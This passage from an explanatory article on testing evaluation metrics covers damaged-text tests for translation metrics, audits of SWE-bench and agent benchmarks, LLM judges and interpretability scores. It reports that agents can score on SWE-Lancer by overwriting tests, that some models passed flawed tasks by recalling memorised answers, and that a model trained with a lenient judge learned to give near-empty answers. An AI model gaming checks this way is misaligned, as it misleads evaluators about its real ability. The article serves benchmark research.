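The damaged texts predicted human judgement very well for questions in Czech and Slovak, and poorly for translations from English. For translation from English into Hausa and from Xhosa into Zulu, the two Llama models gave values between 0.30 and 0.54. The choice of language model also mattered. On MOCHA, the same set of metrics got a meta-correlation of 0.30 with one model's damaged texts and 0.87 with another's. The wording of the instructions made less difference. When Eigler and colleagues tried five versions on the Czech questions, the standard deviation was below 0.06 for every model.

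The high values for translation into Ukrainian are partly an accident of ROUGE's standard software, which discards Cyrillic letters and so can't score Ukrainian text properly. ROUGE therefore does badly both on the damaged texts and against the human ratings, which makes the metrics easier to rank.

A high rank correlation between results on simple tests and on real data can arise just because the tests separate working metrics from broken ones. Suppose four working metrics rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on damaged texts and 2, 4, 1, 3 by agreement with human judgments. The rank correlation is 0, so the damaged texts don't help choose among them. If four broken metrics are added and take the last four places on both lists, in an equally unrelated order, the rank correlation for all eight is 0.76, but the test still doesn't help choose among the working ones.

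A similar effect may occur in the other tasks. BLEU had low or even negative correlations with both damage levels and human ratings, and the versions that match longer phrases did worse. Including several versions of one poor metric can raise the meta-correlation. The high values are therefore good evidence that damaged texts can identify bad metrics, but weaker evidence that they can identify the best of several good ones.

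### How large are the differences that the metric has to judge?

Eigler and colleagues suggest that English-to-Czech translation is a difficult case for metrics because most systems do it well, which leaves little difference between their outputs. They expect metrics to be easier to compare in languages with fewer resources, where translation quality varies more. Their results for Icelandic, which they name as one of these languages, don't fit this explanation well, because its meta-correlations are about as low as those for Czech. The language model may also be worse at producing a particular level of damage in Icelandic, a problem they consider likely for languages with few resources.

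Any metric would look worse on texts that differ little in quality. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. If the quality of damaged texts has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between score and quality is 3/√10, or about 0.95. If the quality of real systems' outputs has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation drops to about 0.45. The metric's errors are the same size in both cases, but for the real systems they are typically larger than the differences in quality.

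The type of difference matters too. A metric that easily detects invented facts may miss slightly unnatural phrasing, and when translations are good, such phrasing may be the only difference between two systems. The low meta-correlations for translation from English would make sense if the damage mainly changed the meaning while the human raters were comparing subtler errors.

By contrast, density's ranking looked reasonable over a narrow range of quality, among eight fairly good generators for CIFAR-10, but broke down when five very bad ones were added. A team choosing between good translation systems should therefore test its metric on small errors, while a hospital that might receive a useless generator should also test its metric on useless data. The moving-data test tested density on useless data by shifting the generated points until nearly all of them lay inside the huge ball around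 an outlier. Many of RESFLOW's samples similarly landed in the balls around unusual photographs.

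## Do current evaluations of language models pass simple tests?

Most evaluations of language models no longer need a person to read each answer. Instead, a program runs tests on the model's code, compares a database with its expected state, or has another language model judge the answer. These scorers are metrics too, and people can test them on simple cases, such as whether they pass a correct answer and fail an empty one. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran such tests on several evaluations that AI developers relied on, and many of the evaluations failed.

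### Correct code that fails

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a problem, and writes a change to fix it. The change counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see, which come from the project's own fix.

Any change that solves the described problem should pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the problems, each reviewed by at least six experienced engineers. They found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%):

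- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for things that the description leaves out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests cover two others that the programmers fixed at the same time.
- The remaining 5.1% have other flaws.

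OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so they are not a random sample. Tests that reject correct solutions are a common reason for failing. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Few of those probably have tests that reject correct solutions, since o3 usually passed them, but some may have tests that accept wrong ones. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its audit of 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures.

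The most obvious sanity check, running the tests on the programmers' own fix, would have missed these flaws because the tests were written for that fix. Testers also need a second correct solution, written by someone who has seen only the description.

The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, so the leading models would have been near the limit of the test, though not necessarily of their ability. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31, but together they are worth 6.2 percentage points, about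 as much as the six-month gain. The flawed tests therefore don't lower every model's score equally, because a model trained on the answers can still pass.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center added the benchmark to its public dashboard as a clearer signal of advanced coding capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In that audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed those tasks, and a group of engineers reviewed them separately.

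| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by the filter |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of reviewed problems | 59.4% | 69.9% or 87.1% |
| Share of the full set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

Some tests in SWE-bench Pro accept incomplete solutions. The agents found this problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers considered it the main problem in 9.4%. That leaves 23% to 25% of tasks with other flaws, mostly overly strict tests or missing requirements. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports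 that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI has an interest in these results, since a flawed test gives it an excuse for its own models' failures. But it also published evidence that its models had memorised answers, and it retracted its own advice. The audits are good reason to distrust the absolute scores. They are weaker evidence about rankings, because OpenAI did not rank the models again after removing the flawed problems.

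Some evidence suggests that lenient tests affect rankings. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems with incorrect code, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A small error can change the ranks of many systems when their scores are close.

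### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench tests whether an AI agent can handle customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent should refuse, so the benchmark counts the task as a success if the database stays the same.

An agent that never does anything should score 0, because it can't look up a booking or apply a rule. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

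The airline score is

score = 0.38 × (share of impossible requests left alone) + 0.62 × (share of possible requests handled correctly).

Suppose one agent handles half of the possible requests and leaves 40% of the impossible ones alone, for a combined score of 0.46. A second agent handles only 20% of the possible requests but leaves 95% of the impossible ones alone, and scores 0.49. The second agent may be refusing because it understands the rules, or because it rarely manages to do anything. The combined score can't distinguish these explanations, but reporting the two percentages separately would help.

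The flaw matters much less for the shop tasks because few of them are impossible. Someone who uses only those tasks can allow for a few free points and doesn't have to reject the benchmark because of them.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks with a checklist. In seven, an agent could pass some tasks without the intended skill, or fail them despite having it. Seven of the ten had scorers that could misjudge whether a task was done. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of them, by overwriting the benchmark's tests. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, relied on live websites that later changed. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

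Some of these problems are easy to fix once found. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one kind of attack, its scorer only checked whether a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run, which inflated scores by 32.5%. The developers also became suspicious when agents passed another kind of attack every time in mock runs, and they found a shortcut. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists several later audits, including work on the newer τ²-bench family.

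### Do free points change the ranking of real models?

A benchmark that gives points to an empty answer can still rank real models correctly if none of them submits empty answers, or if they all get the same number of unearned points.

ComtradeBench failed an audit by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. In this benchmark, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable source, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The original score was based on the format of the submission and the agent's own report of its work. Zhang and colleagues compared that score with F1, which is 1 if the submitted records are complete and correct and 0 if none of them is right.

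| Submission | Original score | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records, with a tidy report | 0.648 | 0 |

Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The scorer was only part of the cause. The software around the model, called the scaffold, retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing to decide. Replacing only the scorer left every model tied. When the models also had to do the scaffold's work themselves, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two older open models.

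Both tests were needed, because the invented records revealed the flaw in the scorer and the script revealed the flaw in the scaffold. The zeros at the bottom need some caution, because the weakest models may have made sensible decisions but failed to write out all the records.

Even with a good scorer, a model's score can depend on the scaffold. On τ-bench, changing the scaffold moved the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed the ranking of models.

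*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined AutoLab, a benchmark in which 24 tasks had shortcuts that let an agent score points without the intended skill. Several agents solved such tasks without using the shortcuts, so their scores on those tasks did reflect the skill. But the paper argues that a benchmark's validity can't depend on current agents ignoring the shortcuts. This is reasonable for a benchmark that people will use for years or train models on, but someone who only wants to know whether one agent earned a particular score can read the records of what it did.

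*CogArena* (2026) shows how developers can use such a test before releasing a benchmark. It puts AI agents through behavioural experiments and checks for certain patterns in their responses. The developers also ran a script that presses random valid keys, with ten sessions on each of ten tasks. Some checks were too easy for the script, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one. After that, the script passed each check in fewer than half of its sessions.

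The script still averages about 31 on the overall score, partly because it always reaches the end of the experiment. A real agent's score therefore means little unless it is compared with 31. The developers adjusted the checks after seeing how this script behaved, so a different trivial agent, such as one that always presses the same key, would be a fairer test of the final version.

### Judges that reward almost nothing

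When answers are too varied for a program to check, developers often ask a language model to judge them. An answer with no content should get the lowest score. However, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes research in which model judges rewarded nearly empty answers and a model trained with such a judge learned to produce them.

Testing the judge against a set of reference scores helps only if those scores are right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a user's simple question whose correct answer was "no". The reference scores were 2 for this answer and 4 for a jumble of unrelated text, so a judge that scored both sensibly would have looked wrong. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but anyone can look for them by checking a sample of the reference scores.

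A judge's mistakes matter more if they follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained fairly small language models to answer factual questions from memory or abstain, using different judges to provide the reward. If a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with it refused 98% of new questions about such capitals.

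The model's overall accuracy and abstention rate did not reveal this loss. Checking the judge on a random sample of correct answers might not have revealed it either, since 11 errors hardly change the average for a large set of questions. A better test would be to group known-correct answers by topic and look for groups that the judge nearly always rejects.

Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needs no judge. It credits the model for giving the answer that most of its own samples from before training agree on. Training with this reward worked as well as training with the correct answers, and the model did not lose the capitals. So, at least on this task, the simple rule worked better than the judge, which had a blind spot.

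### Networks that have learned nothing

Some metrics score what researchers find inside a language model instead of what it writes. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to break down a language model's internal activity into separate features, ideally one for each concept. To test a feature, researchers give a second language model passages that activate it and have that model write a short description, such as "words about economic growth". The score measures how well this description predicts where else the feature is active.

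Many researchers hope that high scores mean the autoencoder has found concepts that the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing a language model's parameters with random numbers, similar to the randomisation test for saliency maps. A random model has learned nothing, so its features should score clearly lower.

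In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The metric did pass an easier test. Its scores fell almost to chance when each word got a new random representation every time it appeared.

The difference between the two tests helps explain the failure. A random network still responds consistently to each word, so its features can be things like "the word *papers*", which are easy to describe and predict. The high score is correct if it is meant to measure how well a description fits a feature, but wrong if it is meant to measure how much the model has learned.

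Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find meaningful features in trained models. They used entropy to measure how many different words activate each feature. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features, while in random models it stayed lower. Entropy is therefore a promising way to tell trained models from random ones, but it doesn't measure abstraction either, because the version with a new representation for each word had high entropy and no meaningful features.

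In 2023, Bricken and colleagues ran an earlier version of the test on one-layer models and got a more reassuring result, with scores that clearly separated trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a gap in their smallest models, though it narrowed as the models grew. The metric passed on the simplest models but failed on larger ones, which are closer to what people want to understand.

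In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. The table shows the scores they highlight.

| What the metric measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
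| How well single features identify known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How well features can be used to edit the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Partly random" covers three set-ups, all of which can still learn something. In the one that matched trained autoencoders on descriptions, each feature starts as a random direction and can move until its cosine similarity with that starting direction falls to 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept at right angles to its starting direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The set-up could therefore have learned a good deal, which makes its high scores less surprising.

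Their test with artificial data is harder to dismiss because the correct features are known. They generated activity from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. In the simplest version, three of the four captured about two thirds of the variation in the data, which would normally look fairly good, but one of the three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real models, all four captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%.

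These results show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without finding the right features. Whether the same autoencoders miss as much in real language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble the activity in those models, which nobody can check directly.

### Explanations with a known cause

Language models can explain their answers, but an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match how the model reached the answer. Normally nobody knows the model's true reason, so Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created cases in which they knew it.

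Zaman and Srivastava edited a model's knowledge in two different ways that lead to the same answer. For example, in one version Rihanna is a researcher and in the other she is a lawyer, so both versions answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version, so a good metric should score it higher for that version. They report how often metrics do this, and compare the result with the 0.5 that random scores would get.

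The table shows five of the metrics on two of the four tasks. In each cell, the result for a Qwen model comes before the result for a Gemma model.

| Metric | What it does to the input | Checking facts | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | replaces the explanation with dots | 0.824, 0.280 | 0.432, 0.266 |
| Early answering | cuts the explanation short | 0.752, 0.416 | 0.468, 0.286 |
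| Adding mistakes | puts errors into the explanation | 0.493, 0.405 | 0.579, 0.417 |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the explanation | 0.561, 0.563 | 0.609, 0.581 |
| Counterfactual edits | adds a random word to the question | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000 |

The zeros are mostly a result of how the test counts ties. Counterfactual edits gives only a yes or no, so both explanations usually get the same verdict, which the test counts as a failure. A metric that ties on 98 out of 100 pairs and picks the faithful explanation in the other two would score 0.02. If ties counted as half a success, it would score (2 + 49) / 100 = 0.51. Such a metric is uninformative, but it doesn't prefer unfaithful explanations.

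The same effect appears between two versions of the same metric. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, the filler-tokens metric scored 0.824 when it measured how much the model's confidence changed, but 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. The comparison with 0.5 is therefore fair only for metrics that rarely produce tied scores.

A third task, which uses analogies between cities and countries, has a more basic problem, because its supposedly right answers may be wrong. To check that the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its own faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On the analogies, this happened less than half the time, so neither high nor low scores on this task mean much.

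The fact-checking task passed the same check almost perfectly, so the metrics' failures on it deserve more weight. With Gemma, the filler-tokens metric scored the faithful explanation higher in only 28% of cases, far fewer than random scores would. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that metrics which cut or remove text may be measuring how the model reacts to strange inputs, the same weakness that Hsia and colleagues exploited to inflate explanation scores. Paraphrasing, which leaves the text looking normal, was the most consistent metric. It beat chance in five of eight combinations of task and model, but usually by only a few percentage points.

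These metrics would be most useful for longer chains of reasoning, where people can't easily tell why a model gave its answer. The fourth task uses questions that take several steps to answer, and no metric did significantly better than chance. But the task has only 200 questions, so a metric would have to score about 0.57 to be significantly better than chance. A metric that worked as well here as paraphrasing did on fact-checking could easily score lower than that. The result therefore rules out that any of the metrics works very well on these questions, but some could still work slightly.
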